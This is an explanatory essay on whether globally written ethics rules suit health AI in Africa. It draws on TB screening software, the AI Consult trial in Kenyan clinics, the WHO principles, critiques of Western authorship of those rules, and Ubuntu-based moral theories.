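# Whose Values Should Guide AI in Global Health: Participatory and Culturally Plural Approaches

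## How AI reaches African health care and who writes its ethical rules

Health AI is software that learns patterns from data and applies them in patient care, public health or health research. Some programs look for disease in X-rays, some answer patients' questions, and some check a clinician's decisions. Much of this software comes from companies in high-income countries, and clinics in low- and middle-income countries now use it too (these are World Bank income groups). Most of the ethical rules for AI also come from high-income countries, and people disagree about whether those rules suit the African communities where the tools are arriving.

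### The tools

People can have tuberculosis in their lungs without coughing, so health workers who screen only by symptoms miss some cases. In Ethiopia, the setting of MSH's *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Screening for TB Case Finding* (2026), the health system has historically detected fewer than 80% of cases. Chest X-rays catch some of the people missed, but many districts have no radiologist to read them, so computer-aided detection software does it instead. The software gives each image a score, and the screening programme picks a cut-off above which health workers ask for a sputum test. A lower cut-off finds more cases but also sends more healthy people for tests, which costs money and causes worry. Choosing the cut-off therefore involves a value judgement, though it looks like a technical decision.

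The World Health Organization (WHO) endorses this software for deciding who needs a TB test. The R2D2 TB Network's *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison of automated chest X-ray algorithms for tuberculosis* compares seven of the products in seven countries, four of them African. In South Africa, a programme that includes AI-read X-rays had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by December 2024, according to Stop TB Partnership figures that Rennie Naidoo cites in Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026). That number counts everyone the programme covered, so the software may have read fewer X-rays. Use will probably grow, because the price is falling. In July 2026 the health agencies Unitaid and CHAI announced deals with two suppliers that cut the cost by up to 65% for public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries, as reported in EATG's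 *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026).

Chatbots for patients often work without a clinician present. In Kenya, the nonprofit Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. Software sorts their questions by urgency, and help-desk staff take over the serious ones. People also put health questions to general-purpose chatbots not designed for their clinic or language. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Horizon 1000* (2026) that many people already use AI to navigate their own care. General-purpose chatbots are probably the hardest of these tools to govern, because a patient can use one that no ministry has approved and get an answer that no nurse sees.

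A lot of the new money is going to decision support for clinic staff. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical help to Horizon 1000, a programme that aims to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. Rwanda will go first, with more than 50 clinics planned, according to Tech Labari's *Rwanda to Pilot AI Across 50 Health Clinics*. Bill Gates named Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*. Rwandan health officials promise that staff will still make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment, according to Africa Briefing's *Rwanda to pilot AI healthcare in clinics*.

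Horizon 1000's progress is unclear. On 23 July 2026, *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026), an article by Rwanda's *The New Times* on allAfrica, still described a pilot and a plan and did not say how many clinics had been reached. Even so, in September the Gates Foundation pledged at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, Bishop (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Bishop that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

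Other projects work outside the clinic. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that, in a pilot in four Ugandan districts, AI-assisted fever surveillance agreed closely with the judgements of Village Health Teams, the local community health workers. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either the software or the health workers were right.

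Gates makes an ethical argument for moving fast. In Rwanda in July, he argued that if AI follows the market, it will serve "a very narrow part of the world", while the most overloaded health workforce is in Africa. *The New Times* carried the speech, and allAfrica republished it as *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). If he is right, more people will die if the rollout waits for agreement on whose values should apply. How many more depends on whether the tools help patients, which is less certain than one might assume from the size of the pledges.

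### One tool, from developer to patient

AI Consult is a useful example because its public record is unusually full. Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, runs it inside its electronic patient records. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with about three years of training and no specialist on site. When the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the system sends the notes without the patient's name to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to write text of its own). The system then shows the officer a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on, though the officer can then ignore the advice.

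In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a case in which the AI tool helped her. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow box drew her attention to his fast heart rate, she listened to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri told the same story at a Gates Foundation event in Dakar in October and added that AI must never take over clinical judgement, according to THISDAYLIVE's *How Gates Foundation is Championing AI to Address Africa’s Development Challenges* (2026).

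OpenAI made the earliest choices when it selected the training data and shaped the model's default behaviour. It does not publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report their randomised trial of AI Consult in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They point out that training data for such models come largely from high-income health systems, so the models may fit local diseases and resources poorly. In *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South?*, a review of 24 studies, Hussain, Bresnahan and Zhuang (2025) concluded that applications trained on rich countries' data need recalibrating before they will work elsewhere.

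Penda did much of that adapting itself. Its team wrote the instructions that the model receives with every visit, including a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines and examples of what should trigger each colour of alert. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how the team set the thresholds in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. The team treated gaps in the patient's history more leniently, because acting on every such alert would have required too drastic a change in how Penda's staff take notes. Setting the thresholds was partly an engineering task, but Penda's staff were also deciding which risks to patients justify interrupting a busy clinician.

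Penda also decided how hard to press clinicians to act on the alerts. In the first month clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, so managers began sending each clinician their rate of unresolved alerts and their ranking against colleagues. Clinicians officially still had the final say, but this monitoring presumably made it a bit harder for them to overrule an alert.

OpenAI funded the 2025 study by Korom and colleagues, took part in the analysis and chose the 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who graded the visits. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, and PATH, a health nonprofit in Seattle, sponsored it. Six family physicians registered in Kenya judged the trial's outcomes. OpenAI had no role in the trial, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical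 advice.

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes unresolved symptoms, emergency care and death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so chance could explain the result. The physicians did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool, and the model cost four cents per patient. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. AI Consult therefore seems to improve the care that clinicians document, but nobody yet knows whether it makes patients healthier.

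Kenya's Ministry of Health, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County also approved the 2025 study, and two counties and the national science commission authorised the trial. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices in Kenya, decided that AI Consult, a tool that comments on diagnoses and prescriptions, fell outside its remit. The trial, with nearly 10,000 patients, therefore went ahead without the board's review.

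The ethics committee at the nonprofit Amref Health Africa made different decisions about consent for the 2025 study and the trial. For the study, it accepted Penda's general consent form, which covers follow-up calls and research on records without names, because Penda was introducing the tool anyway and the researchers used only routine data. In about 78% of eligible visits, the patient had agreed to that form. Patients could use it to decide whether researchers had access to their records, but not whether their clinician used AI. For the trial, research assistants explained to each patient that a tool with AI in it would assist clinicians, and asked for written consent beforehand. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible people declined.

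Agweyu and colleagues credit local researchers and clinicians with codesigning the trial, and they presented the findings to Penda's managers, ministry leaders and other local stakeholders. Patients mostly decided only whether to consent. They also answered follow-up calls and, in 826 cases, completed a satisfaction survey. Kenyans made many of the decisions, so the trial was not a foreign imposition, but the Kenyans who made them were professionals and officials.

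### The principles and their authors

Ethics committees and clinicians commonly judge such choices by principlism, an approach that two American ethicists, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. It has four principles: respect for autonomy (letting people make informed decisions about their own care), beneficence (acting for the patient's good), non-maleficence (not causing harm) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly). No principle outranks the others, and each is binding unless it conflicts with another. When principles conflict, the person deciding has to work out what each requires in the particular case and weigh them.

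All four principles apply to AI Consult. The baby's referral is an example of beneficence. Non-maleficence is relevant because physicians who reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial judged the advice in 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The consent forms concern autonomy. On justice, one might ask why a tool for overstretched health systems was tested in a private urban network that already had regular audits and good digital records, rather than in a rural public clinic.

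However, the four principles don't specify how much weight each should get, so two committees can accept all of them and still disagree about whether a general consent form is enough. Beauchamp and Childress hold that the principles belong to a common morality shared by all morally serious people. Critics doubt this, including some who start from Ubuntu, a family of southern and eastern African ideas that hold that a person becomes a person through other people.

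The WHO's rules for health AI build on this tradition. Goodman, Reis and colleagues (2023), in *Global health and big data*, trace the work to a 2017 consultation that the University of Miami hosted for the WHO. In 2020 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, adopted a global strategy on digital health after more than two years of consultation. The WHO also appointed a group of 20 experts in medicine, law, ethics, technology and human rights, among them members from South Africa and Uganda. The group agreed on six principles, which the WHO published in June 2021:

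1. Protect autonomy. People stay in control of medical decisions, and patients' data stay private.
2. Promote well-being, safety and the public interest. Developers show that a tool is safe and accurate for its intended use.
3. Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility. Developers publish enough about a tool for the public to debate it, and explain it in terms its users can follow.
4. Foster responsibility and accountability. Someone answers for mistakes, and people whom a tool has harmed can seek redress.
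5. Ensure inclusiveness and equity. A tool works for people whatever their income, sex, ethnicity or other such characteristics.
6. Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable. Users keep checking the tool in practice, and its makers limit environmental damage and disruption to jobs.

All four of the older principles are recognisable here. The WHO's additions mostly concern the machine and the people behind it, including who can explain a tool's output and who is liable for it.

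In January 2024 the WHO followed up with guidance on large multi-modal models, systems like GPT-4o that can handle text, images and other kinds of data. WHO lists this guidance under the date 25 March 2025, and a report on research ethics followed in 2026. The multi-modal guidance keeps the six principles and adds more than 40 recommendations for governments, companies and health care providers. For instance, governments should assign a regulator to assess and approve such models for health care, as far as resources permit, and developers should involve patients and other affected people from the early stages of design. By contrast, the device regulator did not intervene in the case of AI Consult, and clinicians did the codesigning. This does not put Penda or Kenya in breach of any rule, because WHO guidance is not binding.

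The WHO's group had African members, but they are less common in the bodies that write AI ethics guidelines in general. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, published in 2019 by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, collected 84 sets of guidelines. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. The search covered five European languages, so it may have missed some documents. *Worldwide AI ethics*, published in 2023 by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, covered 200 documents. About two thirds came from Western Europe and North America, and under 5% came from Africa, South America and Oceania combined.

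Both counts cover AI in general rather than health in particular, and both are getting old. They predate the Continental AI Strategy that the African Union endorsed in 2024. A new count would probably show a smaller gap, though a few years are unlikely to have closed one so large. The counts also record which body issued a document, which is at best a rough guide to whose values shaped it.

People who object to the present arrangement may object to what the standards say, for example that consent belongs to the individual patient or that a tool's makers owe the public an explanation. They may also object to who has the authority to decide. These objections are separate, because a committee in Nairobi can apply principles that two Americans wrote, and an international panel can write a rule that Kenyan patients would have chosen for themselves. With AI Consult, people could disagree about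 which risks deserve a red alert and what patients should hear about the software before they agree to it. They could also disagree about whether OpenAI, Penda, the ministry, the ethics committee or patients should make those decisions.

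## Why rules written in rich countries may not fit

Critics often say that the rules for health AI are Western and so do not suit African communities. They may have any of four claims in mind:

1. Authorship: Africans had little part in drafting the rules.
2. Content: the rules favour the individual over the family and the community.
3. Meaning: people everywhere use words such as "privacy" and "fairness" but apply them differently.
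4. Conditions: the rules presuppose records, regulators, courts and alternative care that a country may not have.

Each of these complaints could be true even if the others are false, and they call for different remedies. For example, a more representative committee would address the complaint about authorship but would not help a patient whose country has no regulator to complain to.

### Authorship

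People who write rules tend to plan for the problems they have met, so a committee with few African members may miss problems that are common in African clinics. There is good evidence that few Africans took part, at least in the older documents. The counts of AI guidelines from 2019 and 2023 found very little African material. The pattern is similar for the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international agreement on the subject, which opened for signature in September 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists five Latin American countries that helped negotiate it and no African ones. No African country had signed it by July 2025.

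African governments have had more of a say elsewhere. In 2021, 193 states adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, according to *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), a paper on Ubuntu and trust in AI. Dozens of African experts informed the African Union's 2024 strategy, and 49 of the Union's 55 member states endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. Voting for a text is not the same as drafting it, and *Beyond Abstract Compliance* argues that the regions that dominate AI still shape the tools through their datasets, standards and ways of measuring, whatever principles the world has agreed on. Still, the claim that rich countries write the rules seems to be true of the older ones and is becoming less true.

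But it doesn't establish the content claim. Inferring that a rule is wrong from who wrote it is an example of the genetic fallacy. African lawmakers have also drafted rules of their own, and the principles in them resemble those a European ministry might publish. One of the AI bills before Nigeria's House of Representatives lists human rights, transparency, fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. A Kenyan bill, as Okolo and Raji summarise it, has five principles, which concern accountability, privacy, safety, diversity and the public good.

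The African drafters may have copied the wording of their bills. Okolo and Raji discuss the "Brussels Effect", the spread of European Union standards to countries that had no part in making them. Lawmakers in Abuja or Nairobi may use the usual words because trading partners expect them, so the bills do not prove that Nigerians and Kenyans endorse the content. Even so, the bills show that we cannot tell what a rule requires from its author's nationality.

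African authorship has made some difference, though new authors seem to have added concerns to the standard list without removing any principles. The African Union's strategy sorts the risks of AI into four groups: environmental, system-level (such as bias and weak data protection), structural (such as unemployment) and risks to African values, whereas the European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by how severe the risk is. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental group to Africa's experience of mining pollution and oil spills.

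Who writes a rule may also matter, apart from whether the rule is good. A patient can reasonably object when a doctor forces the right treatment on her, and so can a country when outsiders impose a good rule on it.

### Content

Under principlism, the rights to consent and confidentiality belong to the patient. Critics reply that an illness can use up a household's savings and damage a family's reputation. If so, a rule that treats the patient as the only decision-maker leaves out other people with a stake in the decision.

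*Designing an SMS reminder intervention to improve vaccination uptake in Northern Nigeria* describes how a team drafted 87 text messages, cut them to 33 and tested those on 57 community members. The team evidently did not think that a mother decides alone whether to vaccinate her child. Some messages told parents that their neighbours had already vaccinated their children. Others invoked religious leaders or the emir, the traditional ruler. One asked husbands to let their wives take the children for vaccination.

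However, just because a husband can block a vaccination doesn't mean he should be able to. The wife in this example may especially need a rule that protects individuals. Alami, Rivard and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, warn that where men control women's access to information and care, a stigmatising diagnosis sent to a woman's smartphone could put her in danger. A husband's control over his wife's care can therefore be a reason either to consult the family or to protect the patient from it.

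The claim about content also overstates how individualist the rules are. Justice is one of the four principles, and the WHO's six include the public interest and equity. A patient who wants her brother to decide for her can usually ask him to. This leaves a narrower dispute over what a clinic should do by default and whether the family has a claim of its own when the patient objects.

There is little direct evidence on that dispute. In the trial of AI Consult, very few patients declined when research assistants asked them individually for consent. This suggests that the individual procedure gave little offence, but nobody offered the patients a family procedure. The content claim would be much stronger if people in a given community had heard both options and rejected the individual one. Researchers would need to ask wives and younger relatives in private, since they have the most to lose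 from a family decision.

### Meaning

People who agree on a list of principles may still mean different things by them. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in 10 countries, all of whom worked on AI in some way and knew a particular culture well. The researchers asked them to define five common values (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) "based on your cultural context".

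The experts tended to describe privacy as belonging to a group. Families decide together what to share, with the family's reputation in mind, and people share information with those they trust rather than with whoever presents a consent form. For the experts, transparency meant being able to question a decision and trace who was responsible for it, which a technical description of the software does not provide. One expert described farmers who became uneasy about sharing their data after they asked how an AI tool had predicted rain and no one could explain it. Fairness meant equity in access and representation rather than equal outcomes, and one expert said "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it".

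These definitions could change whether a health tool counts as fair. A program for reading chest X-rays that is equally accurate for men and women, and for rich and poor patients, would pass a common statistical test of fairness. By the experts' definition, it would still be unfair if only clinics in the capital had it.

Oguine and colleagues call such differences "translation gaps" between global frameworks and local practice. The gap over privacy looks cultural. The gaps over fairness and transparency are less clearly so, because many Europeans and Americans also think that fairness requires access and that transparency requires someone to answer for mistakes. Those two gaps may therefore lie partly between people who study technology's social effects and people who build it.

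The study can't separate these explanations. Five of the experts were based in Africa and only two in the United States or France, so there is no Western group to compare with. The question prompted answers about culture, and none of the experts' listed specialities is health. One of the main quotations on privacy, about Māori families who "talk about us, rather than I", is attributed to a participant whom the paper lists under Bangladesh, so the attribution or the list is probably wrong. Oguine and colleagues say that the interviews do not represent the cultures concerned. The interviews are good evidence that some informed people read these words differently, but they don't show how many do.

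The claim that AI ethics principles can mean different things in different places fits how some African authors treat them. *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* (2026), a pan-African framework for schools, keeps fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, and cites African scholars who want to interpret these principles through relationships. On this view, the same terms can be kept, and the disagreement is about how to apply them.

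Fairness is the most concrete example. Developers usually check a model for unfairness by comparing its error rates across groups, so the result depends on which groups they think to compare. *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* (Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature to find attributes that matter for health AI in Africa, some of which Western fairness work overlooks or defines in ways that fit Africa poorly. The table lists six of them.

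| Attribute | What is different in Africa | How a health tool could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Most people identify by nationality or ethnicity, and health questionnaires rarely ask about race | A check by race could hide failures among particular ethnic groups |
| Ethnicity | The continent has more than 3,000 ethnic groups | The tool could work best for the dominant groups |
| Language | People speak more than 2,000 languages, while colonial languages dominate education and professional life | Speech software could mishear accents or pidgin |
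| Skin tone | Tone affects social status among Black Africans too | A program could miss skin disease on darker skin |
| National income | Most countries are poor, with few scanners and little digital data | Training data could leave their patients out |
| Colonial history | Former colonies often depend on outside funding and technology | Funders' priorities could decide which diseases get a tool |

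Adding these attributes to the standard checks would not be simple. Health systems have not generally recorded ethnicity or skin tone, and developers cannot compare groups without those records. Alami and colleagues also point out that someone could use ethnicity data to persecute a group. Colonial history is even harder to check for. It may explain why a tool is unfair, but most patients in a given country share it, so it doesn't identify a particular group to test.

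Asiedu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, then surveyed experts and members of the public. At least half of the experts thought each proposed attribute was very or extremely likely to make AI perform differently for Africans. Of the 672 members of the public surveyed in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda, between 18% and 36% expected AI to work differently for them, depending on the attribute.

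Experts and the public also disagreed about colonialism. Of 28 experts interviewed, 16 said colonial history affects how AI is applied in former colonies, 10 said it does not, and 2 said maybe. (The paper gives the number of interviews as 28 in one place and 30 in another.) Only 9% of the public saw a definite link between AI and colonialism, while 36% saw a possible one and 55% saw none.

It is hard to say who is right. The experts presumably know more about how models fail, but they had answered fliers and word-of-mouth invitations, so the study may have attracted people with strong views. The members of the public all had at least a high school education, read complex English very well and had heard of AI, so they are probably among the people the tools work best for. This disagreement is a good reason not to treat what experts say about a community as what the community thinks, including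 what the 14 experts say in *Lost in Translation*.

### Conditions

A sound rule can have no effect where the things it depends on are missing. For example, the WHO has a principle that people harmed by a tool can seek redress. To use it, a patient needs a record that software was involved, a regulator or court that will hear the complaint, and the time and money to make it. In most African countries, the majority of patient records are still on paper, according to Asiedu and colleagues. Okolo and Raji count about 38 of 55 African countries with data protection laws that cover automated processing, and they consider those laws insufficient to regulate AI. Kenya has a working device regulator, but it did not review AI Consult.

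Other rules assume that patients can get care elsewhere. A right to refuse an AI-assisted consultation means little to someone who cannot reach another clinic. Alami and colleagues add that people who feel lucky to get any care at all may not feel able to complain about its quality. They also worry that a tool from a rich country may recommend drugs or surgery that the patient cannot get, and that a diagnosis without treatment can bring only stigma. In TB screening, for example, the software might flag people in a village where no laboratory can confirm the result.

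Maintenance is another hidden condition. Alami and colleagues report that between 70% and 90% of the medical equipment donated to low- and middle-income countries fails or does not work as expected, often because a fuse, a manual or training is missing. The figure may not apply to software, which its makers can repair remotely, but somebody still has to pay for updates after the pilot ends. The paper is from 2020 and mostly lists risks that Alami and colleagues foresaw from their own experience, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does.

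Conditions vary widely within one country, which counts against any general claim that African health systems cannot meet the rules. Penda Health had digital records, regular audits and oversight from an ethics committee. A rural clinic a few hours away might have none of these.

A rule isn't necessarily wrong for a country that lacks something the rule depends on. A patient in a country without working courts needs protection more than a patient with a lawyer does. The people running a project could drop the rule, wait until the country can enforce it, or pay for the missing part themselves, for example by funding sputum tests along with the X-ray software. Gates's argument about the harm caused by delay is a reason not to wait, but a much weaker reason to drop the rule.

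Dropping a rich country's rules may amount to ethics dumping, the practice of doing research in a poorer country that would be unacceptable in the researchers' own. Alami and colleagues fear a commercial version, in which companies sell tools in low- and middle-income countries that regulators in high-income countries would not approve, on the logic that "it's good enough for them". They also give the opposing argument that where people can hardly get care, strict requirements may keep out something better than nothing. Perhaps the fairest test is whether well-informed patients would choose the tool over the care they can get, and a company that picks a country because nobody there will check its product has not tried to find out whether they would.

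People who complain of ethics dumping want the protections of rich countries to apply in Africa too, while people who make the content claim want different rules. Someone can consistently want both, for instance the same safety testing with a different consent procedure, but they have to say which rich-country rules should apply in Africa and which should not.

### Whose knowledge and whose data

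Some critics think the deeper problem is which people the makers of rules and tools believe. In a 2007 book, the philosopher Miranda Fricker named this problem epistemic injustice and described two forms of it. In testimonial injustice, people give someone's word less credit because of prejudice, as when a doctor discounts what a village midwife has seen. In hermeneutical injustice, a group lacks the concepts to make sense of its own experience or explain it to others, because it had little part in forming the concepts its society shares.

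*Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy*, a WHO discussion paper from June 2026, applies the idea to AI in health policy. It warns that AI systems may favour evidence that is easy to quantify and comes from dominant institutions, and may push aside lived experience, local expertise and Indigenous knowledge. Suppose a ministry asks an AI system why mothers in one district miss vaccinations. The system will probably summarise published studies, mostly from elsewhere. Community health workers may know that the clinic opens on market day, but no one has published that. The WHO's passage describes a plausible mechanism but cites no study of how often this happens.

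The paper's history is also a small test of the claim about authorship. A research group at New York University prepared the preliminary content, WHO staff revised it, and the outside experts who advised them included people from Uganda, South Africa, India and Brazil. The finished paper warns about the neglect of Indigenous knowledge, even though work on it began in New York. But *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a study of the organisation's exercises in imagining the future of AI, concludes that the WHO uses these exercises to reinforce its own authority over what counts as knowledge.

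In *AI-Driven Health Messaging and Epistemic Justice in the Global South* (2025), Addie and McNealy compared 120 messages about vaccines and maternal health in Nigeria and Kenya. Health ministries and local organisations produced 80 of them. The other 40 came from ChatGPT and from SARAH, a health chatbot that the WHO launched in 2024. The researchers looked at how far each message drew on local knowledge, women's perspectives and local storytelling.

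The AI messages contained more cultural references than the human campaigns, according to Gavi's *Vaccines and motherhood*, an account of the study by its research team. But the references were often shallow or wrong, and included farming metaphors that could put off city readers. One message for young Kenyans read "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!" SARAH was medically precise but stuck to templates, while ChatGPT was livelier and made more cultural mistakes. The ministries and local organisations were more accurate, but they mostly relied on medical authority and made little use of community knowledge. Nearly all the messages, from both sources, treated people as passive recipients of expert advice.

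Campaigns from African ministries had much the same fault as the imported software, which is another reason to judge a message's content separately from who wrote it. The study compares texts, so it doesn't show which messages would get more children vaccinated. Newer models have probably fixed many of the language errors, but fluency alone wouldn't make the messages less condescending.

Foreign institutions can also build tools that work. allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa* found only one chatbot in operation with a measurable effect on public health. The Center for Global Development and the University of Chicago built it with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics for Kenyans and Nigerians hesitant about COVID vaccines.

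It is unjust to dismiss a local belief because of who holds it, without checking whether it is true. Health workers should still counter the fear that vaccines harm fertility, as some of the messages in the Nigeria and Kenya study tried to do, because it is false.

Critics of data colonialism object to outsiders extracting data. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias developed the idea in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), which, as Oguine and colleagues summarise it, argues that extracting data mirrors the earlier extraction of natural resources. In health, a foreign company might train a model on a hospital's records and then sell the model back to it. Addie and McNealy (2025), in *Lessons from Nigeria and Kenya on Digital Colonialism in AI Health Messaging*, compare African control over data with Niger's decision to revoke a French company's permit for a uranium mine. They note that the African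 Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework raises data colonialism directly but has no means of enforcement.

The analogy with uranium mining is imperfect because a hospital still has its records after sharing a copy. Africans can also suffer from too little data collection. According to an earlier version of the fairness study by Asiedu and colleagues, Africa's share of the databases of genetic and other molecular data is about 1%. Tools built on such databases may serve Africans badly. The better objection is to the terms on which the data leave: who agreed, who profits and who could have refused. Moving the servers to Nairobi or Abuja would not settle these questions, since a government can ignore its own villages as easily as a foreign company can.

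### Are "Western" and "African" the right categories?

A sceptic might say that much of this debate rests on two categories that are too crude to be useful. The surveys give the sceptic some support. In the study by Asiedu and colleagues, 61% of South Africans saw at least a possible link between AI and colonialism, compared with 45% across the five countries. An Ethiopian expert saw no obstacle in other countries' colonial history, because Ethiopia had never been a colony. Preferences about health messages vary too. *What message appeal and messenger are most persuasive for COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a survey in five countries, reports that Kenyans leaned towards advertisements about the economic benefits of vaccination and Nigerians towards ones about what other people were doing. (The ratios it prints would normally indicate the opposite, so the difference between the two countries is more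 certain than its direction.)

Communal ideas also exist in the West. Oguine and colleagues recommend that communities interpret AI ethics locally, citing a Catholic source for subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the most local level able to make them. Many European patients involve their families in medical decisions. The Nigerian and Kenyan bills, meanwhile, protect privacy, which suggests that Africans value the individual as well as the group.

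This reply most weakens the claims about content and meaning, because both generalise about what a culture values. It does little to weaken the other two, because one can count the Africans on a drafting committee, or check whether a district has a laboratory, without any theory of African values.

Groups can differ on average even if each contains every view, so categories such as "communal" may still be a useful first guess. But a developer who has read that Africans are communal still doesn't know what a particular patient in Nairobi wants her husband to be told. Differences in practice also don't establish relativism, the view that a moral standard is right or wrong only relative to a culture, because people may apply the same standard differently when their circumstances differ. A ministry that wants to write African values into its rules would have to say which values it means and find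 out whether women in the communities concerned, as well as elders, hold them.

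## Ubuntu and other African moral theories applied to health AI

Many proposals for putting African values into the rules for health AI start from Ubuntu. The word means roughly "humanness" in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, such as Zulu and Xhosa, and the idea that people become persons through other people comes from the proverb *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*. Philosophers have developed this idea, and related ideas from elsewhere in Africa, into moral theories, which an ethics committee can apply more easily than a proverb. But the theories differ on whether a community may overrule one of its members, which is probably what a clinic or research team most needs to know.

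### What makes someone a person

The best-known statement of Ubuntu comes from the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti: "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am." *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* (Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard, 2022) also quotes his preceding sentence, which says that whatever happens to the individual happens to the whole group, and vice versa. Tuberculosis is a fairly literal example, since one person's infection endangers everyone in the house. But it's unclear from these lines who should decide when the patient and the household want different things.

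Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher, made a much stronger claim in 1984. *Person and community in African thought* (Gyekye, 2002) quotes him as saying that, in the African view, the community "defines the person as person", whereas Western thinkers look for some fixed quality such as rationality or memory. On this view, nobody is born a person. People become persons by meeting the obligations that come with their place in the community, and some fail. As evidence, Menkiti said that speakers of many languages, including English, call a baby "it", and that African societies mourn a dead child with far less ceremony than a dead elder.

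The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye rejected both pieces of evidence. Speakers of Akan, a Ghanaian language, use the same pronoun for a baby, an old man and a dog, so by Menkiti's reasoning the old man would not be a person either. Funerals reflect what the dead person achieved, and some elders get very plain ones. The Akan hold back their grief for a child partly because they believe too much of it would leave the mother infertile. Akan speakers do say of a cruel man that "he is not a person", but Gyekye took this as a judgement on the man's conduct. They expect better of him because he is a person. Gyekye argued that people can fail to earn social status but are persons regardless.

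Gyekye called his view moderate communitarianism. He held that relationships only partly make people who they are. People also have reason, a capacity for virtue and the ability to choose, which they can use to question or reject their community's customs. These capacities give people dignity, and therefore rights. However, Gyekye put duties ahead of rights, and he allowed that overriding some rights might "occasionally" be appropriate to protect the community's good. He did not say how to recognise such an occasion, beyond ranking the values at stake.

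Other philosophers doubt that Gyekye and Menkiti disagree so much. *Radicals versus Moderates* contests Gyekye's claim to take rights more seriously than Menkiti did. *A Defence of Moderate Communitarianism* sides with Gyekye on rights but suggests that the "radical" view he attacked is a straw man. Some of Menkiti's defenders say that by personhood he meant a moral achievement. If so, his view need not count against caring for newborns, who have not yet achieved it. But a hospital that adopted his view would need some other account of why it owes care to patients who have not earned personhood.

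### Metz's principle

In *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2011) tried to turn Ubuntu into a single principle for distinguishing right actions from wrong ones. He picks out two things that African writers tend to value in a community. The first is identity, which means that people think of themselves as "we", take pride or shame in what the group does, and pursue joint projects. The second is solidarity, which means that people help each other out of sympathy and for the other's sake. Workers and managers in a firm, for example, may identify with each other without much solidarity, while an anonymous donor shows solidarity without identity. Together, identity and solidarity make up what English speakers would call friendship, in a broad sense. For Metz, an action is wrong to the extent that it fails to respect friendship or people's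 capacity for it.

Metz says that people should honour friendly relationships rather than produce as many of them as possible. Suppose a doctor could kill one healthy patient and use her organs to save three others. A rule to maximise friendly relationships could recommend the killing, because more people would survive to have them. Metz's rule would forbid it, because it promotes friendship by very unfriendly means.

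On this account, dignity comes from the capacity to relate to others in this way, whereas Immanuel Kant based it on autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. Because Metz thinks dignity depends on having the capacity, not on using it, a scoundrel has as much dignity as a saint, and a prisoner in solitary confinement keeps hers. A few human beings, such as babies born without most of their brain, lack the capacity. Metz accepts that they lack dignity in his sense, but points out that Kant's theory has the same problem. He thinks they still matter morally for other reasons, for example because others can love them.

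Violating someone's human rights then means severely degrading this capacity, usually by treating her in a very unfriendly way when she has done nothing comparable. Metz compares kidnapping with quarantine. Both may involve locking someone in a room, but the kidnapper's victim is innocent, while a person with a deadly infection who refuses to stay away from others is endangering them. Force is acceptable only when necessary to counter comparable unfriendliness.

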